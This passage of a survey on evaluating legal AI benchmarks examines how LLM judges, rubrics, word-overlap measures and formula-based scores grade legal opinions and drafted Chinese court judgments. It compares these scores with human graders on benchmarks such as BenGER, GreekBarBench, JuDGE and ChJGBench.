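| Candidate judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
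| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.809 | 0.715 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.814 | 0.710 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.614 | 0.749 | 0.847 |

The team chose Gemini 3 Pro. It led only on consultation, but the other two each did much worse on one task. The small gaps in the table mean little, because 10% of the drafting tasks is only four tasks and 10% of the consultations is only six.

In Nagl's review, a single expert's marks correlate with the experts' average at 0.84 to 0.88. Gemini 3 Pro's correlation is almost as high, but the comparison favours the experts because the average includes each expert's own marks. A fair comparison would measure each expert against the average of the others.

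### BenGER's cases and marking scheme

BenGER (May 2026) has 596 exam-style cases that require a full written solution and 531 short questions that require a yes or no with reasons. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, receives the facts, the reference solution and the answer. It marks case solutions on ten dimensions.

| Dimension | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct result | 20 |
| Knowledge of definitions, provisions and scholarly disputes | 15 |
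| Subsumption | 15 |
| Finding all the issues | 10 |
| Right legal bases in the right order | 10 |
| Depth on the main problems | 10 |
| Opinion style | 10 |
| Structure | 5 |
| Legal language | 3 |
| Citation form and care | 2 |

Unlike PLawBench's rubrics, this scheme is the same for every case, and only the model solution changes. The total converts to the German scale, where the pass mark of 4 requires 50 points. An answer to the scooter case that said only "R must pay under section 823(1) BGB because R was careless" could get most of the 20 points for the result, but it would fail because it would get very few for definitions, subsumption or style.

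The judge's instructions include two rules from German grading practice. The judge should give comparable points to a defensible solution that differs from the model solution, and it should not deduct points twice for the same error. Suppose an opinion on the scooter case wrongly finds that R was not negligent, and therefore never discusses the cost of the mirror. The judge should deduct points for the negligence step but not for the missing discussion of damages, because the opinion is consistent with its earlier finding.

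The short questions have a simpler scheme, with 40 points for the result, 25 each for legal knowledge and subsumption, and 10 for clarity.

### Models, people, and people with models

Nagl and colleagues tested 12 systems without search tools. They also had 33 people, mostly law students, solve the 15 new cases, with a limit of two hours per case. These participants could always use statutes, legal databases and the internet, and the team decided at random for each task whether they could also use any language model. Participants wrote 65 solutions without AI and 155 with it. The table shows the judge's average marks for eight of the systems and for people working with and without AI.

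| | 15 new cases | 581 journal cases | Journal cases passed | 531 short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 | 58.7 | 76% | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 61.8 | 83% | 83.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 78% | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9 | 51.5 | 50% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58.6 | 49.7 | 46% | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.1 | 50.1 | 45% | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 13% | 69.5 |
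| Llama 4 | 37.8 | 36.1 | 4% | 70.1 |
| People with AI | 65.7 | | | |
| People without AI | 50.0 | | | |

The short questions separate the systems much less than the cases do. Llama 4 passed only 4% of the journal cases, but on the short questions it scored level with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which wrote much better case solutions. On the cases, weaker systems with downloadable weights often wrote a well-formed opinion about the wrong provisions. The leading systems sometimes wrote more than 2,000 words but earned at most half marks for subsumption and depth.

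AI raised people's marks by 15.7 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.6 to 22.4. Among the 23 people who worked in both conditions, the gain was 13.1 points. The true gain may be larger, because less experienced participants skipped more tasks without AI than with it, which made the group without AI stronger than it would otherwise have been.

People with AI did no better than the leading models alone, which averaged 65.8 on the same cases. The team didn't record how participants used the models, so it's possible that models largely wrote some of the high-scoring solutions. The experiment shows how well a mixed group does when it can use chatbots, but not how much lawyers' judgment adds to a model's draft.

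### Can the judge replace a reviewer?

To check the judge, the team selected 45 solutions to the new cases, 15 each by people without AI, people with AI, and models. Three reviewers marked each one without knowing who had written it. On average, the highest and lowest of the three marks were 23.9 points apart on the 100-point scale, or 5.2 grade points.

Nagl and colleagues consider this comparable to Hufeld's result, but Hufeld's 6.47 points come from 15 or 16 marks per answer. Three graders with the standard deviation in Hufeld's study would be only about 3.1 points apart. BenGER's reviewers therefore seem to have disagreed more than Hufeld's graders, despite having a marking scheme. This may be partly because converting to grade points stretches differences between good answers.

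The judge's marks had a correlation with the reviewers' average of 0.76 on the 30 human-written solutions and 0.64 on the 15 model-written ones. For comparison, an extra human reviewer's marks should in theory correlate with the average of the other three at about √(r × r₃), where r is the reliability of one reviewer and r₃ that of the average. This gives √(0.63 × 0.84) = 0.73 for all the solutions and √(0.69 × 0.87) = 0.77 for the model-written ones. By this estimate, the judge is about as good as another reviewer on human-written solutions and worse on model-written ones. But with only 15 model-written solutions, the true correlation for them could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.87.

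The team also used the alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues (2025), a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human reviewer. Suppose three reviewers give a solution 50, 60 and 70 points, and the judge gives it 64. For the first reviewer, the researcher compares both her mark and the judge's with the other two. Hers is 10 and 20 points away from them, while the judge's is 4 and 6 points away, so the judge wins on this solution.

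The researcher repeats this comparison for every solution the reviewer marked. The model judge beats the reviewer if a significance test shows that it wins often enough, with an allowance of 15 percentage points because it is cheaper than a lawyer. The researcher does the same for each reviewer, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers, which is a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat two each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and a Qwen model beat one at most. On model-written solutions, GPT-5.4 mini beat none of the reviewers.

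The sample is too small to settle the question. The test's inventors recommend 50 to 100 solutions per reviewer, but BenGER's reviewers each marked between 7 and 21. The judge would have failed if it had beaten one fewer reviewer, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewers it beat runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Its failure on model-written solutions is also uncertain, because in a small sample even a good judge may not win often enough for a significant result. Passing is also easier when the reviewers disagree more, and LEXam's judge passed the same test against three experts who agreed only moderately.

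The failure matters more than the pass, because a benchmark's ranking is based entirely on marks for model-written answers. Averaging over many cases still cancels out much of the random error. When five other judges re-marked the 12 systems on the new cases, their rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with the original. Pass rates varied much more, from 58% under Claude Opus 4.7 to 88% under the Qwen judge. BenGER's broad ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but a claim such as "this model passes three quarters of the cases" depends heavily on the judge.

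### Why counting shared words worked

ROUGE and similar measures did better on BenGER than their poor reputation suggests. On the 45 solutions, three of them correlated at 0.68 to 0.72 with the reviewers' average, close to the judge's results. Measures that compare meaning were less consistent, and the simplest correlated at only 0.32.

The form of the German opinion probably explains this. Good solutions to the same case cite the same provisions, repeat the same definitions and set out the steps in the same order, so they share many phrases with the model solution. Longer solutions also share more words with it, and the correlations fell when the team controlled for length.

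Word overlap is a poor way to mark a single answer, as the ROUGE-L example about Zhao's mirror showed. A developer could also raise a model's score by training it to imitate the style of model solutions. In other kinds of legal writing, word overlap works badly even on average. Nagl cites a study of legal summaries in which the correlation between experts' marks and ROUGE was 0.13 to 0.21. On BenGER's journal cases, however, one of the meaning-based measures ranked the 12 systems almost exactly as the judge did (0.97), so a measure that takes little compute can serve as a rough check on a ranking.

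### Other ways to give the judge a standard

*GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) uses highlighted passages in a reference solution for grading, instead of a list of points. It has 310 questions from the Greek bar exams of 2015 to 2024. In one case, a dermatologist's assistant treats a patient with pure acid from a mislabelled bottle. The solution holds the assistant liable under Article 914 of the Greek Civil Code and the dermatologist under Article 922, the rule on employers. Lawyers highlight the passages on the facts, the cited articles and the analysis in different colours, then mark the few words in each that an answer must include. The judge scores each of the three parts from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average.

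To test the method, two Greek lawyers marked five models' answers to 87 questions, and seven models acted as judges with and without the highlighted passages. The team measured how well the judges' rankings of the five models agreed with the lawyers'. For each pair of tested models, it calculated the confidence that one was better, once from the lawyers' marks and once from the judge's. The agreement score is 1 minus the difference between these two confidence levels, averaged over all pairs. The two lawyers' agreement with each other was 0.85.

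| Judge | Without marked passages | With marked passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

The passages helped the stronger judges, had almost no effect on two others that are not in the table, and made grading worse for the two judges that were weakest at using them. So a more detailed standard helps only a judge that can follow it. The judges' own scores also come from very few tested models, so a judge can score well by separating the good models from the bad ones. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.40, the highest of 13 models and above the human candidates' average of 7.78. But the official examiners, rather than GPT-4.1 mini, marked the human candidates.

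OAB-Bench (2025) grades answers with the Brazilian bar's official guidelines, a commented model answer and a table of points for each part. Chlapanis and colleagues object that the guidelines are so complex that applying them requires an expensive judge model, OpenAI's o1, at about $50 for each tested model. By comparison, marking all 13 models in the Greek benchmark cost less than $60. When OAB-Bench's judge re-marked real exam scripts, it was off by an average of 0.04 to 0.28 points per item. But there were only three scripts, as Nagl points out, and all three had passed, so the check doesn't show whether the judge would recognise a failing answer.

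Like BenGER, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, work with German case solutions, but they test the grader on real students' work. They had 27 models mark 71 take-home solutions to a criminal-law case and 16 timed solutions to a public-law case. The prompt contained either the instructions alone, or also the grading scheme, the model solution or both. They measured agreement with the human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones:

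QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two marks) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

GPT-5 did best when it had both documents, scoring 0.91 in public law and 0.60 in criminal law. With neither, it scored 0.58 and 0.31. If a judge's marks are spread like the human ones, a score of 0.91 means the two typically differ by about 1.7 points on the 18-point scale. A score of 0.60 means they typically differ by about 3.2 points, nearly the difference between a bare pass and a mark in the middle of the class.

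The criminal-law solutions were more than four times as long, at about 6,600 words, and a legal expert had reconstructed the grading scheme from the lecturer's guidance. Either factor could have made agreement harder. The public-law figure is the best result from 27 models and four prompts on 16 solutions, so it probably overstates how well GPT-5 would do on the next exam. The added documents lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1, so they don't help every model.

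Al Zubaer and colleagues also pooled the marks of several open-weight models, which raised agreement by up to 0.15 above that of the best model in the pool. Pooling helps because, as with human graders, averaging cancels errors that differ from judge to judge, though not errors that all the judges share. It lets a university keep exam scripts on its own computers with less loss of accuracy.

In a Thai study by Akarajaradwong and three colleagues (2026), three bar examiners and a set of LLM judges used the Bar Council's eight-level scale to mark 15 essays, some written by people and some by models. On a measure where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, the examiners' agreement was 0.75 where the marking rules were explicit and 0.36 overall. The marks of the three main LLM judges had correlations of 0.52 to 0.76 with the examiners' marks. On points the rules didn't cover, most LLM judges followed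 the majority of examiners, so pooling their marks would only have made the minority's defensible view less visible.

LexRubric (2026), a Chinese benchmark of consultations and exam questions, divides the standard into 12,337 criteria, each testing one point. On 50 answers, the judge and the experts agreed on individual criteria with a kappa of 0.59. Their rankings of the tested models had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so they put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. Nagl gives no figure for how well the experts agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much better than 0.59 a judge could do.

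| Benchmark | Standard for the judge | Human check | Judge's agreement with humans | Humans' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLawBench | Rubric for each question | Three experts per sampled answer | Correlation 0.72–0.86 | 0.84–0.88 |
| BenGER | Model solution and ten general criteria | Three reviewers, 45 solutions | Correlation 0.76 (human-written), 0.64 (model-written) | Reliability of one reviewer 0.63 |
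| GreekBarBench | Marked passages in the model solution | Two lawyers, 87 questions | Ranking agreement 0.86 | 0.85 |
| OAB-Bench | Official table of points | Official marks, three scripts | Average error 0.04–0.28 points per item | Not reported |
| GradeLegal | Model solution and grading scheme | Official marks, 87 scripts | QWK 0.60 (criminal), 0.91 (public) | 0.91 (public) |
| Thai bar essays | Eight-level scale and reference answer | Three examiners, 15 essays | Correlation 0.52–0.76 | 0.36 |
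| LexRubric | Small criteria for each question | Experts, 50 answers | Kappa 0.59 | Not reported |

The figures in different rows are not comparable, since each study measures agreement in its own way. A correlation also ignores constant errors. A judge that gave every answer three grade points too many would correlate perfectly with the lawyers' grades but pass many students who should fail.

### Does the judge favour its own family?

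In BenGER, GPT-5.4 mini marks answers from two OpenAI systems, including itself. In PLawBench, Gemini 3 Pro is the judge and marks its own answers too. Language models can recognise their own writing and rate it higher, so these judges might inflate their own scores and those of related models.

Nagl and colleagues reply that the ranking hardly changed when judges from other companies marked the same solutions. This rules out a large bias but not a small one. The first and last of the 12 systems are more than 30 points apart on the new cases, and no plausible favouritism would reverse their order. The top three are within three points of each other, so a small bias could decide their order.

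The BenGER paper also argues that a judge that favoured related models would agree more with humans on model-written solutions, but the judge agreed less. This argument is weak, because a judge that gave undeserved points to only some models would also agree less with humans on model-written solutions. A better test would compare the judge's marks with the reviewers' marks for each company's models. BenGER has too little data for that test, because the reviewers saw only one solution by GPT-5.4 and one by GPT-5.4 mini.

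The judge's marks for model-written solutions were about half a point below the reviewers' average, so it did not inflate them in general. The more lenient judges in the comparison gave marks 6 to 18 points above that average. GPBam limits the problem differently, by taking the median mark of three judges from different companies.

### Does it reward length?

Language models used as judges outside law tend to prefer longer answers, and so do human graders, according to the studies Nagl collects. Across the 12 systems in BenGER, average solution length and average mark on the new cases correlate at about 0.6.

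The correlation between length and score doesn't show bias by itself, because an opinion that treats every issue needs space. Llama 4's solutions averaged 691 words, which is probably too short for a full case. Extra words didn't help above a certain length. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with about 1,400 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored ten points lower with about 2,350. The judge also gave many long solutions low marks for subsumption and depth.

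An evaluator could test whether the judge rewards length by taking one solution, adding paragraphs that repeat the facts and restate definitions, and checking whether the judge scores the padded version higher than the original.

### Does it insist on the reference solution's route?

BenGER's judge compares every answer with one model solution, so it may undervalue an answer that reaches a defensible result by a different route. Such answers were among those on which the judge and the reviewers disagreed most.

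Nagl and colleagues point out that the judge is prompted to accept defensible alternatives. They also found that the more words a solution shared with the model solution, the lower the judge's mark was relative to the reviewers' average. The opposite would be expected if the judge favoured solutions worded like the model solution.

The second reply has two weaknesses. First, a judge that avoids very high and very low marks would produce the same pattern, because good solutions tend to share more words with the model solution and also lose points when marks are squeezed towards the middle. Second, an answer can use the same standard definitions and citations as the model solution but take a different approach to the main problem.

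The scooter case could be used for a more direct check, because Chinese scholars disagree on whether unlawfulness is a separate element. A researcher could write two equally good opinions that differ only on this point, give the judge a model solution that follows one of the views, and compare the marks. A fair judge would give both opinions the same mark. According to Nagl, nobody had tested an automatic grader of legal answers with alternative solutions like these when he completed his survey in October 2026.

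## Scoring drafted judgments and court documents

A judgment ends in an order that names a person and a sum of money, a charge or a prison term. A program can compare these details with the court's actual judgment, so benchmark builders can rely less on an LLM to score drafted judgments than to score legal opinions, which end in advice. They still have to score the reasoning behind the order and decide what counts as correct when another court could lawfully have ordered something else.

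### The parts of a Chinese judgment

The Supreme People's Court prescribes the format of Chinese judgments. Hu, Kong and colleagues divide a judgment into six parts for ChJGBench. In the scooter case, the parts would look like this.

| Part | In the scooter case | In ChJGBench |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The court, the case number, Zhao as plaintiff and Chen as defendant | The model receives it |
| Background | Zhao claims 200 yuan. Chen replies that the scooter stuck out into the cycle lane. | The model receives it |
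| Findings of fact | Chen was reading a message and rode into the scooter, which stood inside the bay. | The model receives it |
| Reasons | Chen was at fault and caused the damage, so he is liable under Article 1165(1). | The model writes it |
| Order | Chen must pay Zhao 200 yuan. | The model writes it |
| Footer | Notice of any right to appeal, the judge's name, the date and the seal | Left out, because it is mostly standard wording |

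The model has to write both the reasons and the order. In the courts' own versions, these average 715 Chinese characters in total, and the order, which is the part that binds the parties, takes up 120 of them, or about a sixth.

Three other Chinese benchmarks set the task differently. *JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the facts and requires the whole judgment. *CaseGen* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into four tasks. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) has the model write the judgment on appeal.

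| Benchmark | Test cases | The model receives | The model writes | Main scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuDGE | 501 | Facts | The whole judgment | Fixed rules and similarity scores |
| CaseGen | 500 | The real documents from earlier stages | Defence statement, findings, reasons or order | LLM judge |
| AppellateGen | 1,000 | First-instance judgment and new facts | Second-instance judgment | LLM judge |
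| ChJGBench | 3,462 | Header, background and findings | Reasons and order | Formulas applied to details that a model extracts |

### What similarity scores miss

The easiest way to score a drafted judgment is to measure how closely it resembles the real one. ROUGE-L measures shared word sequences. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word's meaning in context as a list of numbers. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

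Stock legal phrases inflate all these scores. Hu, Kong and colleagues give an example in which the real judgment convicts a man named Luo of theft under Article 264 of the Criminal Law, for entering a home and taking goods worth about 1.01 million yuan. A second text convicts him of fraud under Article 266, for tricking people out of 1 million yuan. The second text gets both the crime and the main provision wrong, but it scores 0.70 on ROUGE-L and 0.91 on BERTScore because it shares the real judgment's stock phrases. On ChJGBench's own measures, it scores 0 for the charge and 0.25 for the provisions.

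BERTScore also differs little between good and bad texts. When LexiLaw, a small Chinese legal model, wrote findings of fact for CaseGen, the LLM judge gave them 1.18 on a scale that starts at 1, but their BERTScore was 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the best findings, and their BERTScore was only 78%. Word overlap followed human marks fairly well on BenGER's German opinions, but a single word can make a judgment wrong while barely changing the overlap.

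### Charges, provisions and penalties in JuDGE

The JuDGE benchmark contains 2,505 criminal cases, 2,004 for training and 501 for testing, and covers 142 charges. Su, Hu and colleagues kept only judgments with at most 1,000 characters of facts, so the benchmark has no very complicated cases. Two law students checked each judgment, including whether the sentence was reasonable, and the team dropped any case on which the students disagreed.

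The team compares the drafted reasons and result with the real ones using METEOR and BERTScore. It relies on fixed rules alone for the charges, provisions and penalties. Chinese judges introduce the reasons with words such as "the court holds that" and the order with "the judgment is as follows", so a program can find each part and pick out the charges, provisions, prison term and fine. If the program can't read a drafted judgment, it records these details as empty or zero. The team found that the program handles over 99% of real judgments in standard format.

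The program calculates an F1 score for the charges and a citation F1 for the provisions. For prison terms and fines, it uses

score = 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b),

where a is the model's figure and b is the court's. Suppose the court imposed a fine of 10,000 yuan. A prediction of 8,000 scores 1 − 2,000/10,000 = 0.8, and a prediction of 12,500 scores 1 − 2,500/12,500 = 0.8 as well. The result is always the smaller figure divided by the larger. Half the court's fine and double the court's fine both score 0.5. For errors of the same size in yuan, a fine that is too high therefore loses less than one that is too low: 12,000 scores 0.83, while 8,000 scores 0.80.

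The table shows four ways of using the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The last row comes from *JUSTICE* (Wu, Zhang and Li, 2026), whose system finds statutes and one similar case, then predicts the provisions, charge, prison term and fine before writing the judgment.

| Method | Charges | Provisions | Prison term | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Trained on JuDGE's judgments | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
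| Trained, with search | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| JUSTICE | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Training made the citations much better but did not improve the prison terms. JUSTICE did better on both. It scored lower on a second set of cases its builders compiled, at 0.90 for charges and 0.65 for prison terms.

Scores for charges are high partly because the court's findings can reveal the charge. In the example that Su, Hu and colleagues print, the court found that the defendant "defrauded" the victim of 81,000 yuan by pretending to arrange medical treatment for the victim's father.

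In JuDGE, Su, Hu and colleagues also found that early legal models often copied the examples in a prompt instead of writing about the new case. HanFei, which was trained on legal texts, scored 0.87 for charges when it received only the instructions and 0.11 when the prompt also contained examples.

### One stage at a time in CaseGen

CaseGen tests a model on drafting four documents from a lawsuit. In the scooter case, the model would first write Chen's defence from Zhao's complaint and the evidence. Next, it would write the findings of fact from the complaint, the defence and the evidence, then the court's reasons, and finally the order. At each stage it receives the real earlier documents, so a weak draft of the defence doesn't affect the findings.

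To write findings of fact, a model needs the contents of the evidence, but judgments usually list evidence only by name. Li, Ye and colleagues therefore paid five legal experts to write out what each document contained, working backwards from the court's findings. A case has about eight pieces of evidence on average. The experts left out anything that might be false, so even with these descriptions a model never has to weigh conflicting evidence.

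GPT-4o scored every text from 1 to 10 against the real document, which its instructions set at about 8. Three lawyers also scored the texts that three of the models wrote for 50 of the cases. The table gives GPT-4o's average first and the lawyers' average second.

| Model | Defence | Findings | Reasons | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.97 / 4.76 | 4.58 / 4.98 | 6.19 / 5.56 | 4.46 / 6.02 |
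| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.91 / 4.66 | 4.75 / 5.98 | 5.77 / 5.46 | 4.00 / 5.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.83 / 4.16 | 3.99 / 5.50 | 5.66 / 5.32 | 3.88 / 5.78 |

No other model in the test did better than the best of these three at any stage. All of them are now old.

On average, the LLM judge scored the orders lowest of all the stages, while the lawyers scored them highest. The lawyers' scores are easier to explain, because by that stage the model has already read the court's own reasons, which normally make clear who wins.

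Li, Ye and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.75 between the judge and the lawyers and conclude that the method is reliable. Ranking the three models at each stage by their averages in the table gives exactly this figure. The judge and the lawyers ranked the models identically for the defence and the reasons, but two neighbouring models swapped places for the findings and the order. Ranking three models per stage can't show whether the judge marks a single document correctly, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The lawyers marked 600 documents, so the team could have checked the judge's marks directly. The lawyers also agreed only moderately with one another, with kappas of 0.43 to 0.54.

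### Thirteen measures in ChJGBench

ChJGBench covers 1,650 civil, 1,022 criminal and 790 administrative judgments, sampled to include rare types of case. Hu, Kong and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-Plus, to extract details such as the charge or the amount to pay from the drafted judgments. Fixed formulas, rather than the model, turn these details into scores. The table shows the best score among the nine tested models on each measure.

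| Measure | Formula | Criminal | Civil | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions | F1 by statute and article | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.578 |
| Disputed issues | Matched points | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Reasons | Matched points | 0.758 | 0.722 | 0.735 |
| Charges | F1 for each defendant | 0.977 | | |
| Main punishment | Smaller figure / larger figure | 0.786 | | |
| Fine | Smaller figure / larger figure | 0.611 | | |
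| Repeat offender or not | F1 averaged over yes and no | 0.753 | | |
| Mitigating circumstances or not | F1 averaged over yes and no | 0.974 | | |
| Claims upheld, partly upheld or rejected | F1 averaged over the three | | 0.828 | 0.852 |
| Payments | Smaller figure / larger figure, for each payer | | 0.758 | 0.441 |
| Other orders, such as annulling a decision | Matched points | | | 0.796 |

The team counts 13 measures because it treats the claims and payments in civil and administrative cases separately.

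For the matched points, Qwen3-Plus splits the court's text and the model's text into single points and labels every pair as equivalent (1), partly equivalent (0.5) or not equivalent (0). A program then matches the points one to one to maximize the total, W. With m points in the court's text and n in the model's, the score is 2W / (m + n). Suppose the court gave three reasons and the model gave five, of which two match fully and one partly. Then W is 2.5 and the score is 5/8, or 0.625.

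This score depends on how finely Qwen3-Plus splits a text. If it found four points in the court's reasons but split the same reasons in the model's text into eight, at least four of the eight would stay unpaired, and the score could not exceed 8/12, or 0.67. The team instructed Qwen3-Plus to use the smallest reasonable points but did not test whether it splits texts consistently.

The next table gives each model's average score across the measures for each type of case. Every model received the same three worked examples and ran three times.

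| Model | Criminal | Civil | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.801 | 0.730 | 0.677 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.774 | 0.701 | 0.676 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.776 | 0.658 | 0.653 |
| LegalOne (8 billion parameters) | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.572 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.772 | 0.634 | 0.624 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.763 | 0.682 | 0.642 |
| Grok-4 | 0.752 | 0.680 | 0.666 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.525 |
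| WisdomInterrogatory | 0.367 | 0.395 | 0.334 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score in all three types of case, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasons closest to the courts' in criminal cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in civil and administrative cases. LegalOne, a small model with legal training, scored about as well as much larger models on criminal cases but worse than them on the other two types.

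Eight of the nine models scored near the maximum on charges, between 0.960 and 0.977, and the background section they receive can already contain the prosecution's charge. The measure barely distinguishes these eight models, although Hu, Kong and colleagues suggest that it can help to tell strong models from weak ones because the scores vary widely. Almost all of that variation comes from WisdomInterrogatory, a legal model that scored 0.468.

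Provisions were the most consistent weakness, especially outside criminal law. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.232 on them in civil cases and Qwen3-Max 0.216, although both did much better in administrative cases. The low civil scores may be partly because courts decided the older cases under statutes that the Civil Code has since replaced. The team doesn't report scores by year, which would show whether this is so.

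The formulas also miss some serious mistakes. Qwen3-Plus converts the main punishment to months and ignores any suspension. If the real court gave a suspended sentence of one year, which the defendant would normally spend at liberty, a draft that imposes a year in prison gets full marks. Six months of public surveillance, which offenders serve in the community, counts the same as six months in detention. A death sentence with a two-year reprieve counts the same as one without, although courts usually commute reprieved sentences to imprisonment. For fines and payments, the scorer considers only the people whom the real court ordered to pay. A model that correctly ordered Chen to pay 200 yuan but wrongly ordered his employer to pay as well would lose no marks on payments.

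### Checking the model that extracts the details

To test the extraction, the team took 1,000 cases and made 5,000 questions with known answers, such as the amount of a fine in a given passage. Qwen3-Plus answered 99.56%, 99.22% and 99.44% of them correctly in three runs, an average of 99.41%. The description doesn't make clear how many passages came from model-written judgments, which could be less regular than a court's own text and harder to read.

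Three legal professionals and Qwen3-Plus separately labelled 50 pairs of points for each of the three measures. Qwen3-Plus agreed with the majority of the professionals on 133 of the 150 pairs. Its kappa was 0.89 for administrative orders, 0.82 for disputed issues and 0.70 for reasons. The paper gives no figure for how well the professionals agreed with each other.

Many of the disagreements about reasons concerned drafted judgments that used a different but legally plausible argument. Qwen3-Plus is instructed not to treat such an argument as equivalent just because it is sound and reaches the same result. ChJGBench's score for reasons therefore measures how closely a model follows one judge's argument.

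### One court's sentence as the right answer

The problem is sharper for numbers, because the law often leaves the judge a wide choice. In JuDGE's example, the man who defrauded his victim of 81,000 yuan received 14 months in prison and a fine of 20,000 yuan. His prison term falls within the lowest of the three levels for fraud in Article 266 of the Criminal Law. That level allows up to three years in prison and leaves the amount of the fine open.

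| Predicted sentence | Score against 14 months | Within the range of up to three years? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.29 | Yes |
| 10 months | 0.71 | Yes |
| 20 months | 0.70 | Yes |
| 48 months | 0.29 | No |

The formula gives the unlawful sentence of 48 months the same score as the lenient but lawful one of 4 months, although a defence lawyer would appeal against the first and accept the second.

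Discretion also limits how high any model can score. Suppose half of all judges would give a defendant 10 months and the other half 14. A model that always answers 10 scores 1 against the first group and 10/14 = 0.71 against the second, an average of 0.86. Answering 14 gives the same average, and answering 12 gives 0.85. No model could average more than 0.86, even if it could predict how judges split, and neither could a second judge deciding the case afresh. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.786 for punishments may therefore be close to what a second judge would get, or well below it. Nobody has measured how a second judge would score on ChJGBench or JuDGE.

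Judges probably have more discretion over fines than over prison terms, since Article 52 of the Criminal Law requires only that they set fines according to the circumstances of the crime. This would help explain why fines score lower than prison terms in both benchmarks.

Civil awards raise the same difficulty. Suppose two judges reduced Chen's payment because Zhao was also careless, one to 160 yuan and the other to 140. Scoring one award against the other would give only 140/160, or 0.875.

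The score does more harm when researchers train a model on it. *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with a reward for each judgment it drafts. Sixty percent of the reward depends on matching the real court's provisions, charges, prison term and fine, and 30% on BERTScore. The last 10%, called reasoning quality, depends only on the length of the draft's reasoning and how little it repeats itself. The method raised a small model's citation F1 from 0.67 to 0.72 and its score for prison terms from 0.64 to 0.66, while its score for fines fell slightly. A model trained this way learns to guess what one court did, including any regional habit or mistake in the old judgments, and the reward doesn't check whether the law allows the sentence.

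A fairer scorer would treat the two questions separately. A program could check whether each sentence is within the range that the provision allows, and the benchmark could report how many fall outside it. To assess the choice within the range, several judges could sentence the same sample of defendants from the facts alone, and the spread of their sentences would show how large a gap is normal. JuDGE's law students already judged whether each real sentence was reasonable, and they could judge a model's sentences the same way.

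### Judgments on appeal

An appeal court reviews an earlier judgment and decides whether to uphold it. Chinese appeal courts can also re-examine the facts and accept new evidence. Suppose a court orders a tenant to pay three months' rent, and the tenant then finds a bank receipt for one of those months. The appeal court has to recognize that the receipt changes the result and explain why.

AppellateGen contains 7,351 pairs of first- and second-instance judgments from 2021 to 2024. Yang, Wang and colleagues matched them by the case numbers that appeal courts cite, then had a language model confirm each match. Experts checked 5% of the pairs and found about 96% of those correct. The model being tested receives the first judgment and any new facts. The task leaves out the appellant's arguments, although a real appeal court would begin with them. The new facts come from the appeal judgment, so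 they may hint at the result.

The test set has 500 cases in which the appeal court upheld the first judgment and 500 in which it changed the judgment or sent the case back. Always answering "uphold" would therefore be right half the time. The best result was 67.2%, from Qwen3-235B in a system that identifies the disputed issues, searches the statutes, predicts the outcome and then drafts the judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 66.5% without that system. The difference means little, because a smaller Qwen model in the same system scored between 58% and 66% over three runs. Two legal models scored 35% and 37%, well below chance, perhaps because many of their drafts contained no clear ruling.

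In the full collection, appeal courts upheld 89.3% of the judgments, so the balanced test makes a model look more useful than it would be in practice. Among 1,000 ordinary appeals, about 107 should end in a changed result. A model that is right about 67% of the time on both kinds of case would find about 72 of these, but it would also overturn about 295 correct judgments, so about four out of five of its reversals would be wrong.

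An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored the text from 0 to 5 for the ruling, the facts, the law and the logic. The best average was 2.5. On 50 cases, its scores had rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.77 with those of four legal experts, and agreement was weakest on the facts. Word overlap was even less useful here, since a model can get a high score by copying the first judgment. When Qwen3-8B used the four-step system, its ROUGE-L fell from 0.313 to 0.272, but its outcome accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.3%.

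### Pleadings, contracts and other countries

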